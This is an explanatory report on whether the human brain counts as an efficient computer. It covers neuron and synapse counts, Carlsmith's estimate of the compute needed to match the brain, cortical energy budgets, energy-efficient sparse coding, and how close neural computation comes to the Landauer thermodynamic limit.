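# Is the brain an efficient computer? How evolution and physics constrain neural design

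## What does it mean to call the brain an efficient computer?

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts to take in signals from the senses, store some of the information they carry and control the body. Because it does all this on so little power, neuroscientists and engineers often call it an efficient computer. The phrase has several meanings, and the brain does well by some and badly by others. The meaning also matters for the practical question of how powerful a machine would have to be to do what a brain does. People have reached opposite answers to that question from the same facts about the brain.

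### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that sends them. The axon splits at its far end, and each ending meets another cell at a synapse, a junction with a gap of about 20 nanometres. Pumps in the neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which leaves a voltage of about -70 millivolts across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold near -55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the neuron fires a spike, a brief, all-or-nothing pulse that travels down the axon.

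When a spike reaches a synapse, it can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses the gap and shifts the receiving neuron's voltage. The expected size of that shift is the synapse's weight. Weights change with experience, and these changes are a large part of what neuroscientists mean by learning in the brain. The effect of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic operation, and in many estimates it counts as one or a few steps of arithmetic.

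The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, puts 16 billion of these in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the total to a study of four male brains and showed that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other count he found, from five elderly women, gives 61 to 73 billion.

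Synapses are harder to count. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 in *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015), and Carlsmith (2020) uses 10^14 to 10^15 in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* provides a rough check. It describes a piece of human cortex, half the size of a grain of rice, that held about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, or about 9,400 synapses per neuron. At that ratio, the cortex alone would have 1.5 × 10^14 synapses.

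Carlsmith assumes that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, a lower rate than in many older estimates. Multiplying this rate by the number of synapses gives between 10^13 and 10^15 synaptic operations a second for the whole brain.

### Five measures of efficiency

People who call the brain efficient most often mean that it uses little energy per operation. Dividing its 20 watts by 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second gives 2 × 10^-14 to 2 × 10^-12 joules per operation, including all the brain's upkeep. The 2026 paper *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that in electronics, adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 2 × 10^-14 joules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 × 10^-9. So a chip's arithmetic alone takes no more energy than the brain's. The brain's advantage is that a synapse stores its weight where the spike arrives,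 so the weight doesn't have to be fetched from a separate memory. Chips narrow the gap by using each fetched number many times. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information, called the Landauer limit.

Computation per unit of volume matters for an animal because it has to carry its brain in its skull. The review *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives the brain a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres. At that volume, each cubic centimetre handles very roughly 10^10 to 10^12 synaptic operations a second. A computer that fills a building may be acceptable with far less computation per unit of volume.

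Speed is the time a computer takes to produce an answer, which is different from the number of operations it performs per second. Engineers usually measure operations per second in FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The V100, a graphics chip that Carlsmith uses for comparison, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, which is within the range for the brain's synaptic operations per second. But the chip's clock runs at about 10^9 cycles per second, much faster than neurons fire. The brain compensates for slow neurons by having many of them, which helps only when a task can be split into parts that run in parallel.

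Operations per task measures a system's method by counting the steps it takes to do a job, regardless of how much energy or time each step uses. Two programs on the same chip can take very different numbers of steps to sort the same list.

Finally, data efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. The program became stronger than any human player, so this comparison overstates the gap at equal skill, but no human could play enough games in a lifetime to learn by its method.

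Suppose someone multiplies two four-digit numbers with pencil and paper, which takes a minute, then recognises a friend's face, which takes about a tenth of a second. The table compares the whole brain's activity during each task with what a machine needs for the same task.

| | Multiplying two numbers | Recognising a face |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 60 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Energy at 20 watts | 1,200 joules | 2 joules |
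| Synaptic operations in the brain | 6 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^16 | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Operations in a machine | 1 FLOP | about 10^9 FLOP |
| Brain's operations per machine operation | about 10^15 to 10^17 | 10^3 to 10^5 |

Energy per synaptic operation is nearly the same in both columns. The same cells do the work, and *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) estimates that goal-directed thinking uses only 5% more energy than rest. The number of operations per task differs by about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Most of the synaptic operations in the left column had nothing to do with the multiplication, since the person was also breathing, sitting upright and seeing the page. But counting only 5% of them still leaves at least 3 × 10^13 synaptic operations to produce the result of a single FLOP.

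The figure for face recognition is less certain. It comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer study, and is for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, used here as a substitute for a face recogniser. Such networks make mistakes that no person would make, and Carlsmith allows a further factor of 10 to 1,000 for fully human performance. With that allowance, the brain's ratio for recognition falls to between 1 and 10^4. The brain is therefore passably efficient at recognising faces but very inefficient at arithmetic.

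### Efficient given what?

Jamadar and colleagues describe the brain as "remarkably energy-efficient considering its computational power". They also note that it makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its resting energy. In Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), Jamadar calls the brain "hugely metabolically demanding", and in infants its share of resting energy is closer to half. Both descriptions can be true because the first compares the brain's energy use with its computational power, and the second compares it with the rest of the body.

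There is a similar ambiguity about which limits the design should be judged under. Carlsmith lists limits that evolution faced and that apply much less to engineers. The brain had to fit in a small volume, use little energy, grow and maintain itself, develop from a small genome, and work with slow and unreliable parts. Natural selection also could not redesign it from scratch. Any of these limits can make a brain worse than what an engineer without that limit would build. But selection can also bring the design close to the best possible under the limit, because animals that waste a scarce resource tend to leave fewer offspring. The best design under given limits, called a constrained optimum, may be a poor design once those limits are gone.

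Synapses are unreliable, and the brain uses large numbers of neurons to represent the same quantity. The neuroscientist Markus Meister, whom Carlsmith interviewed, thinks this is probably because a single neuron cannot do it robustly. If the neurons' errors are independent, averaging over N of them divides the typical error by the square root of N, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the neurons. A hundred may be exactly the right number for neurons this noisy, even though ninety-nine of them would be unnecessary in a digital circuit that makes almost no errors.

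A small formula separates the two issues. Pick one measure on which lower is better, such as operations per task. Let C be the brain's cost on it, C_lim the lowest cost of any design that obeys the brain's limits, and C_free the lowest cost of any design at all. Then

C / C_free = (C / C_lim) × (C_lim / C_free).

The ratio C / C_lim measures how far natural selection fell short of the constrained optimum, and C_lim / C_free measures how much worse the limits make the best possible design. Neither can be less than 1, since lifting a limit only adds designs to choose from. Evidence that some part of the brain is close to optimal usually shows that C / C_lim is close to 1. It doesn't establish the size of C_lim / C_free, which could be 1 or a million. That second ratio also depends on what is being measured. For example, a small skull might make an animal much slower without increasing the operations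 it needs per task. A claim that the brain is efficient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which limits are assumed.

### How much compute would be enough?

This report uses Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute, meaning the number of operations a machine would need to do what a brain does. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and made the estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to forecast progress in AI. He gives most weight to a method that estimates how much arithmetic would be enough to model each of the brain's signalling parts.

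Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic operation. One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's weight, and the rest is a margin for complications. At 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic operations a second, this makes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. To determine when neurons fire, he allows another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons. The low end covers a simple threshold rule applied every 10 milliseconds. The high end covers the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the flow of ions through the membrane, run at 10,000 steps a second. Across all neurons, this also makes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He guesses that learning fits within the same range and that the brain's other signals, such as slowly diffusing chemicals, add little.

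Carlsmith thinks that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a plausible range, that 10^15 is probably enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10^21. These are his subjective judgments. The experts he spoke to were not a representative sample, and he suspects that they leaned towards low numbers. Some evidence also supports much higher numbers. A network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate a single cortical neuron in detail needs about 10^10 FLOP/s, which would mean 10^21 for a whole brain. Carlsmith still finds the reasons to go below his range stronger than the reasons to go above it.

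All of these figures concern how much would be enough. Carlsmith compares his task to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge over a river and knows of only one bridge there. Counting its bricks may show that 100,000 are enough, but not that 60,000 would be too few. One working design is enough to prove that an amount is sufficient, but proving that it is necessary requires ruling out every design that uses less, including those nobody has thought of.

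He also tries the method on the V100, a chip whose capacity engineers already know. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at 10^9 clock cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10^14, so the estimate is too high by a factor of 200,000. Nobody knows whether counting synapses overestimates the brain's computation in the same way. The method could also give an estimate that is too low, if the model leaves out something the brain's performance depends on.

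"Enough" also assumes the right software, enough memory, and connections fast enough to keep the arithmetic units supplied with data. It refers only to running a trained system, since training takes additional computation. ResNet-152, an image-classification network, took about a billion times as many operations to train as it uses to classify one picture.

### Two rival conclusions

One conclusion is that an engineered system could match the brain with far less compute than the brain's own activity suggests, because much of that activity results from biological limits. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, as one would expect if most of the neurons repeated and steadied a few signals. An engineer with reliable parts could compute with the ten variables directly. Slow cells, a small genome and an inherited body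 plan would have forced further workarounds that a machine doesn't need. A count of synaptic operations would then be a very loose upper bound on the compute needed.

Natural selection may instead have produced methods that machines cannot easily equal. Nervous systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years with little energy to spare, so they probably exploit any physical process that computes efficiently, including analog and chemical processes that a digital machine can imitate only inefficiently. Evolution has achieved similar efficiency in cells, where the machinery that assembles proteins works within about one order of magnitude of the Landauer limit. People also learn many skills from far less experience than machines have needed. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on Carlsmith's study, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally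 efficient and take up most of its resources. For those tasks, the compute that suffices would be little more than the compute that is necessary.

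## What does the brain spend its energy on?

Energy is the easiest of the brain's limits to quantify because almost everything a neuron does uses the same chemical fuel. Researchers can estimate how much fuel each process uses, compare the total with the whole brain's consumption, and work out how much signalling the brain's energy supply can support.

### From glucose to a spike

The brain runs on adenosine triphosphate, or ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when one of its phosphate groups splits off. Brain cells make ATP from glucose delivered by the blood. Jamadar and colleagues report that each molecule of glucose yields 30 to 32 molecules of ATP. The brain keeps almost no reserve, so even a brief interruption in its supply can make a person lose consciousness.

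Cells lose part of the energy in glucose as heat when they make ATP. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that the human brain has about 9.6 watts available as ATP, about half the 20 watts usually quoted, and that the cortex gets 4.4 watts of this. One ATP molecule supplies about 10^-19 joules. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) cites a measurement of 9.8 × 10^-20 joules in brain tissue.

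Neurons use much of their ATP to pump ions. The sodium-potassium pump, a protein in the cell membrane, uses one ATP to push three sodium ions out of the cell and bring two potassium ions in. This keeps the ion concentrations inside and outside the cell unequal, which stores energy much as a battery does. A spike uses some of this energy as sodium rushes in and potassium flows out. The pump then has to restore the difference, so the ATP needed for a spike depends on how many ions crossed the membrane.

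The membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, sets the minimum number of sodium ions that must enter a neuron during a spike. One square micrometre of membrane stores about 10^-14 coulombs per volt. A spike changes the voltage by about 0.1 volts, which takes 10^-15 coulombs, or about 6,200 sodium ions, per square micrometre. Pumping them out again takes about 2,100 ATP molecules. A typical neuron in the human cortex has 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex. This axon is 0.3 micrometres thick and has a surface area of about 94,000 square micrometres, so each spike requires at least 2 × 10^8 ATP molecules in the axon alone.

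Real spikes use more energy than necessary because sodium briefly flows in while potassium flows out, and the two currents partly cancel. The physiologist Alan Hodgkin estimated from work on the squid giant axon that this overlap makes four times as much sodium enter as necessary. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) reports that later recordings from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, gave a factor of only 1.24.

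A spike also uses energy at the synapses. The axon's endings take in calcium and release transmitter, which cells then have to collect and repackage. The transmitter also opens channels in the receiving neuron, which must then pump out the sodium that enters. Even a silent neuron uses energy, because sodium constantly leaks in and the neuron has to pump it out.

### Energy budgets

In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up the energy costs of signalling in rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies, dendrites and synapses. They took the size of a typical neuron, its number of synapses and the ion flows at each step from published measurements, then calculated the ATP those flows require, assuming an average of 4 spikes a second per neuron. They estimated that spikes used 47% of the signalling energy, the effects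 of transmitter on receiving neurons used 34%, and maintaining resting voltages used 13%.

The earlier estimate used Hodgkin's factor of four. When Howarth and colleagues replaced it with 1.24, the share for spikes fell to 21% and the share for receiving synapses rose to 50%. With an allowance for upkeep, their total came to 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Measurements in rats range from 33 to 50, and Howarth's team thinks uncertainty about upkeep is the most likely reason for the gap.

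*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) applies Attwell and Laughlin's method to human neurons, which have longer branches than rat neurons and, by Lennie's estimate, about 17,500 synapses each. By this method, a human spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules, or about 2 × 10^-10 joules, 3.3 times as much as a rat's. Currents in the receiving neurons account for 52% of this energy and the axon for 33%. A successful transmission at one synapse uses about 1.6 × 10^-14 joules, close to the energy of a 32-bit addition on a chip.

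Yu and colleagues drew up a newer human energy budget in 2018, which Jamadar and colleagues use in their review. In this budget, about 70% of grey matter's energy goes to signalling and 30% to resting voltages and upkeep. In white matter, which consists mostly of long axons in an insulating sheath, only 18% goes to signalling.

The table gives all four budgets as shares of the total energy that grey matter uses. The rodent columns are based on an assumed 25% for upkeep.

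| | Attwell and Laughlin, rodent | Howarth and colleagues, rodent | Lennie, human | Yu and colleagues, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currents at receiving synapses | 26% | 38% | 7% | 49% |
| Spikes | 35% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 4% | 7% | under 2% | 12% |
| Resting voltages | 10% | 15% | 38% | 20% |
| Other upkeep | 25% | 25% | about 48% | 11% |

In every budget except the oldest, synapses use more energy than spikes. Estimates of the share used by receiving synapses range from 7% to 49%, and estimates for upkeep range from 11% to about 48%. Lennie's figure for upkeep is high because he relied on experiments in which blocking the sodium-potassium pump cut energy use by only about half. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) measured how oxygen use changed when upkeep processes were blocked one at a time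 in slices of young rat brain. Rebuilding the two main components of the cells' internal skeleton took 25% and 22% of the oxygen, and making fats took 18%, while making proteins took little.

These budgets describe the cerebral cortex, and other regions spend their energy differently. In the cortex of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, Howarth and colleagues estimate that maintaining resting voltages takes 54% of signalling energy. Each tiny granule cell there uses about a sixtieth as much energy as a large Purkinje cell, but granule cells outnumber Purkinje cells 274 to 1, and each has a long axon to keep charged.

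### How many neurons can be active at once?

Lennie used his figure for the energy used per spike to estimate how often neurons in the human cortex can fire. He calculated from measurements of glucose consumption that the cortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute, of which about half, 1.7 × 10^21, goes to the sodium-potassium pump. Maintaining resting voltages uses 1.3 × 10^21 of that, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes and their effects. Across 19 billion neurons, this is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second.

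Neurons active in a task fire much faster than this. Lennie counts ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 a second, as a strong signal. Even if every other neuron stayed silent, the cortex would have enough energy for a strong signal in only 1 neuron out of 312. An average of 1.8 spikes a second across the cortex would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

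This calculation is sensitive to error because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. If maintaining resting voltages took a quarter less energy than Lennie estimated, the sustainable firing rate would nearly double. Howarth and colleagues' lower estimate of the energy per spike makes less difference, because most of the energy is used at the synapses. It raises the rate to about 0.22 spikes a second. When Lennie set all the main uncertain quantities to values that favour low-energy spikes, he got 0.94 spikes a second, enough for a strong signal in about 1 neuron in 50.

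Yu and colleagues' energy budget gives a result in between. Jamadar and colleagues use it to estimate that the synaptic transmission following one spike uses 1.58 × 10^9 ATP. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* estimates that a cortical neuron uses 1.9 × 10^9 ATP a second in all. If that is right, 49% of this energy would support 0.6 spikes a second, or a strong signal in about 1 neuron in 80. Lennie's conclusion that perhaps fewer than 1% of cortical neurons can be strongly active at once is therefore plausible, but 2% is also possible. All of these rates fall within the 0.1 to 1 spikes a second that Carlsmith assumes.

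Individual regions can temporarily use more energy than average. When a person goes from darkness to looking at a flickering pattern, glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half. Lennie calculates that this would support strong signals in 1 in 63 neurons, or at most 1 in 25. Other regions must then use less, and he suggests that having to share energy is one reason people can attend to only a few things at a time.

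### Computation and communication

These budgets divide energy use by what happens in the cell, so they don't show how much goes to computing. Levy and Calvert (2021) divided it by function in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*. They estimate that the human cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP on computation and 3.5 watts on communication, 35 times as much.

*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary on Levy and Calvert's work, explains the distinction between communication and computation. Communication carries information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, while computation turns an input into a different output. In Levy and Calvert's theory, a neuron computes by estimating a hidden quantity from the signals it receives, and the time between its spikes encodes the estimate. They count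 spikes and transmitter release as communication because these only deliver the result.

The ratio of communication energy to computation energy depends heavily on how the two are defined and on the details of the energy estimates. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) defined computation differently and assigned 99.998% of a neuron's energy use to communication, which makes the ratio about 50,000. But if all the energy that Yu and colleagues assign to synaptic transmission counts as computation, computation in grey matter uses more than twice as much energy as spikes and transmitter handling combined.

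The figure of 35 therefore depends on how computation is defined, unlike the brain's 20 watts. Under one reasonable definition, sending results takes much more energy than computing them, even though Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron's computation alone uses 10^8 times the physical minimum. Chips have a similar imbalance, since fetching numbers from memory takes far more energy than adding them.

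### Why rare spikes are efficient

If spikes take a lot of energy, a brain should use them where they carry the most information. In *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, Levy and Baxter (1996) showed that the code that can represent the most is usually not the most energy-efficient.

Their argument is simplest for a neuron that is either active or silent in each short slot of time. Let p be the probability that it is active. The information it can carry per slot, in bits, is

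H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p).

This is greatest, at one bit, when the neuron is active half the time. But a rare event is more surprising than a common one, so the information per active slot keeps rising as p falls. If energy went only to active slots, the best code would use as few of them as possible. Silence also costs energy, however, because the neuron has to maintain its resting voltage. Let a silent slot cost 1 unit and an active slot cost r units. The average cost per slot is then

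E(p) = (1 − p) + rp,

and the most efficient code is the one with the highest H(p)/E(p). Setting the derivative to zero gives a short condition for the best p:

p = (1 − p)^r.

By Lennie's estimates, firing ten spikes in 200 milliseconds takes a neuron more than 100 times as much energy as resting for the same time. The results below use r = 100.

| Share of slots active | Bits per slot | Bits per active slot | Energy per slot | Bits per unit of energy |
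|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 0.043 |
| 3.3% | 0.21 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 0.049 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 0.010 |

A neuron gets the most information from each unit of energy when it is active 3.3% of the time. It then carries only a fifth as much information as it could, but gets two and a half times as much per unit of energy as it would when carrying the maximum. Efficiency falls fairly slowly above this level, and a neuron that is active 10% of the time is only about an eighth less efficient. The best share also doesn't depend much on which costs count as fixed. Including all of the cortex's upkeep lowers r to about 48 and raises the best share to about 6%.

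The whole cortex could not sustain strong activity in even 3% of its neurons, because they would need about nine times the energy that Lennie found available for spikes. He concludes that less than 10% of the cortex can have this share of its neurons strongly active at once.

According to the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey in Quanta Magazine, a neuron would send the most information per second at about 250 spikes a second, but the most per ATP at fewer than 10, and the average rate is about 4. The observed rates are much closer to the energy optimum than to the information optimum, as one would expect if natural selection favoured information per ATP. The match is only rough, though, because Levy and Baxter's formula leaves out noise and treats each neuron as independent. Synapses that often fail to transmit also save energy.

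The brain could also save energy by not signalling what it can already predict. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, researchers trained artificial networks to keep their simulated energy use low. The networks learned to predict the next input and inhibit the expected part of it, although the training objective didn't include prediction.

### Precision also costs energy

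In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) found that mouse brains can save energy without their neurons firing less. They restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the animals weighed 15% less. Before each recording, they let the mice eat until full so that momentary hunger would not affect the results. They then recorded from neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes.

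The excitatory currents entering these neurons were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice, so pumping the ions back out took 29% less ATP. The neurons still fired as often as before because they had compensated for the weaker currents. Their electrical resistance was 22% higher, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike.

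Both changes also amplified noise. Ion channels open and close partly at random, and with a higher resistance each random current changes the voltage more. With the threshold closer, more of these fluctuations set off a spike. Each neuron in the visual cortex normally responds best to edges at a particular angle, and in the food-restricted mice the range of angles that made a neuron fire was 32% wider.

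This affected what the mice could see. In one test, they had to swim towards the correct one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. The food-restricted mice matched well-fed mice when the patterns differed by 10 degrees but did worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Ten days of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, restored the neurons' precision to normal in food-restricted mice.

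Excitatory synaptic currents account for 57% of the visual cortex's signalling energy, by the estimate Padamsey and colleagues use, so the same change across the whole visual cortex would save about a sixth of that energy. The experiment suggests that a well-fed brain spends energy on precision that it can give up when food is scarce, as a constrained optimum should when the constraint tightens. A follow-up study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, indicates that the response differs between males and females, so it does not generalise to all mice.

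### Why hard thinking costs so little extra

The brain doesn't save much energy by resting. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thinking adds 5% to its energy use, which comes to about 1 watt, or some 20 kilocalories over a full day. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, traces the finding that rest saves little energy to work done more than fifty years earlier by Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues.

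A resting brain is also computing, so such a small increase does not mean that thinking takes little computation. *The restless brain* cites estimates that 60% to 80% of the brain's energy goes to signalling, but it advises caution about their basis. People at rest remember, plan and let their minds wander, and their brains keep regulating the body. When they turn to a task, energy use rises in the regions needed for it and falls in some that were busy at rest. The 5% is the net increase across the whole brain.

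Jamadar and colleagues also describe theoretical work suggesting that a much quieter brain would be slow to start on a new task. The brain may have to spend energy on constant background activity to stay ready to respond. An engineer could instead design a computer to shut down parts it isn't using and restart them later.

### What abundant power would change

The designer of a machine with plenty of power has less reason to keep its units silent. In the example with r = 100, a unit that is active half the time carries 4.7 times as much information per slot as one at the energy optimum, so about a fifth as many units could carry the same information, at two and a half times the energy per bit. The designer could also run each unit faster and use stronger signals that stand out from the noise.

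These changes save units and time but not operations. The unit that is active half the time needs about three times as many active slots to convey each bit, and in each active slot it sends signals to thousands of synapses. Scarce energy has therefore probably led the brain to use fewer operations per task than it otherwise would.

Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's compute already includes this reduction in activity, because he assumes such a low firing rate. A machine that updated each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every 10 milliseconds would perform 10^16 to 10^17 synaptic operations a second, 100 to 1,000 times as many as he counts. To avoid that extra work, its hardware would have to skip the inactive units, but chips that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time usually process the zeros too.

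## How close is the brain to the thermodynamic limits of computation?

Estimates of the ratio between the brain's energy use and the minimum that physics allows range from about 10 to 10^8 or more. Researchers largely agree on how much energy the brain uses but disagree about the minimum. Some base it on the laws of thermodynamics alone, while others add assumptions about how any practical device has to work.

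### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. The reasoning starts from entropy, which measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. If W states are equally likely, the entropy is

S = k ln W,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 therefore contributes k ln 2. To erase the bit is to set the cell to 0 whatever it held before. Only one possibility then remains, and since ln 1 = 0, the cell's entropy has fallen by k ln 2.

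By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the cell's surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Adding entropy ΔS to surroundings at absolute temperature T takes TΔS of heat. Erasing one bit therefore releases at least

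E = kT ln 2.

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, kT is 4.3 × 10^-21 joules, so kT ln 2 is 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. Cold air outside the head doesn't lower this figure, because the brain can get rid of entropy only through the blood and skull around it.

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, not to computation in general. Adding two numbers and keeping only the sum loses information, because many pairs have the same sum. If one of the numbers is kept too, subtracting it from the sum recovers the other, so no information is lost. A step is called logically reversible if its input can be worked out from its output, and the limit sets no minimum energy for such a step.

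The table compares some events in brains and chips with the limit. The figures for synapses and spikes come from Lennie's energy budget, and those for chips come from Carlsmith.

| | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 3 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Splitting one ATP molecule | 10^-19 | about 30 |
| Erasing one bit in a current chip | 3 × 10^-16 to 3 × 10^-15 | 10^5 to 10^6 |
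| One transmission at one synapse | 1.6 × 10^-14 | 5 × 10^6 |
| One FLOP on a V100 chip | 3 × 10^-12 | 10^9 |
| One spike and all its effects | 2 × 10^-10 | 7 × 10^10 |

These events do different amounts of work, so the table is not a ranking.

### A factor of 10^8

Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron uses about 10^8 times the ideal minimum energy for each bit it computes, counting only the 0.1 watts they assign to computation in the cortex. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Dividing 0.1 watts among 16 billion cortical neurons gives each about 6 × 10^-12 watts. If a neuron fires once a second and each spike carries 6 bits, it uses 10^-12 joules per bit, or about 3 × 10^8 times the minimum.

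An earlier paper, *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014), accounts for part of this energy. It treats the neuron's membrane as a 300-picofarad capacitor that incoming signals must charge from -66 to -50 millivolts before the neuron fires. By its formula, this takes 2.7 × 10^-13 joules per spike. At 6 bits per spike, that is more than 15 million times the limit per bit. Including leaked charge and the inhibitory signals that oppose the charging raises the figure about a hundredfold.

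Levy and colleagues nonetheless found one step that seems close to the limit. If 5,000 excitatory inputs together raise the voltage by 16 millivolts, each contributes about 3 microvolts on average. Random thermal motion makes the voltage of such a membrane fluctuate by about 4 microvolts (√(kT/C), where C is the capacitance). The average input is therefore about as small as it could be without being lost in the thermal noise. But 3 microvolts is what remains of each input after inhibition and leakage cancel most of it, and the neuron has to use energy for the whole input. So even if this step is efficient, the process around it still uses a lot of energy.

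### An upper bound on the brain's computation

Carlsmith used the Landauer limit to estimate the most computation the brain could be doing. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the limit of 3.0 × 10^-21 joules per bit gives about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits, and 20 watts could power at most 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Digital multipliers also erase intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate that an efficient circuit for n-bit numbers erases 8n² bits, or 512 for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

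These figures limit a machine that does ordinary FLOPs, but the brain may compute in some other way. To use them to bound the compute needed to match the brain, we must also assume that the brain's smallest useful step erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that step.

Paul Christiano doesn't think the energy needed to erase bits can establish this bound by itself. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he imagines proteins that directly multiply a list of numbers by a large matrix. If the operation were reversible, the Landauer limit would allow the proteins to do it with almost no energy, while a digital machine would need many FLOPs to imitate it. Evolution might have used such operations from the start if they were available.

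Experts disagree about whether reversible steps can avoid the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*, the physicist David Wolpert argues that they can't in a machine that is used repeatedly. The machine has to store enough information to undo its work, and erasing that information before the next task cancels the energy savings. Riedel counters that a reversible machine can clear its intermediate results by running the computation backwards. It then has to erase only the inputs and outputs, which for most interesting problems are much smaller than the intermediate results.

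Wolpert also doubts that the simple formula fits the brain. The formula assumes two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, but the brain continually takes in new information, its bits are correlated over long distances, and it exchanges heat with several surroundings. He accepts 7 × 10^21 as a rough first estimate of the most bits the brain could be erasing, but he expects the real number to be far lower and thinks a rigorous estimate would take a large research project.

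The energy that the brain's known mechanisms dissipate is better evidence for an upper bound. Christiano is willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. About half of the brain's 20 watts reaches its cells as ATP, which gives them about 10^20 molecules a second. If Christiano is right, that is enough for at most about 10^19 FLOP/s. The Landauer bound alone permits the 10^21 FLOP/s that results from scaling up Beniaguev and colleagues' model of a single neuron, but this tighter bound would rule it out.

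Some process in the brain could be much more efficient than those neuroscientists know about. Ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, are only one or two orders of magnitude above the limit, depending on the estimate. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, suggests in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* that slow chemical reactions close to equilibrium might do useful work while dissipating less than kT per step. He has no evidence that these reactions matter for thought and would expect them to add little to the compute needed. Spikes and transmitter release depend on diffusion and dissipate a lot of energy, whereas engineers who want to avoid dissipation use signals that keep moving by inertia.

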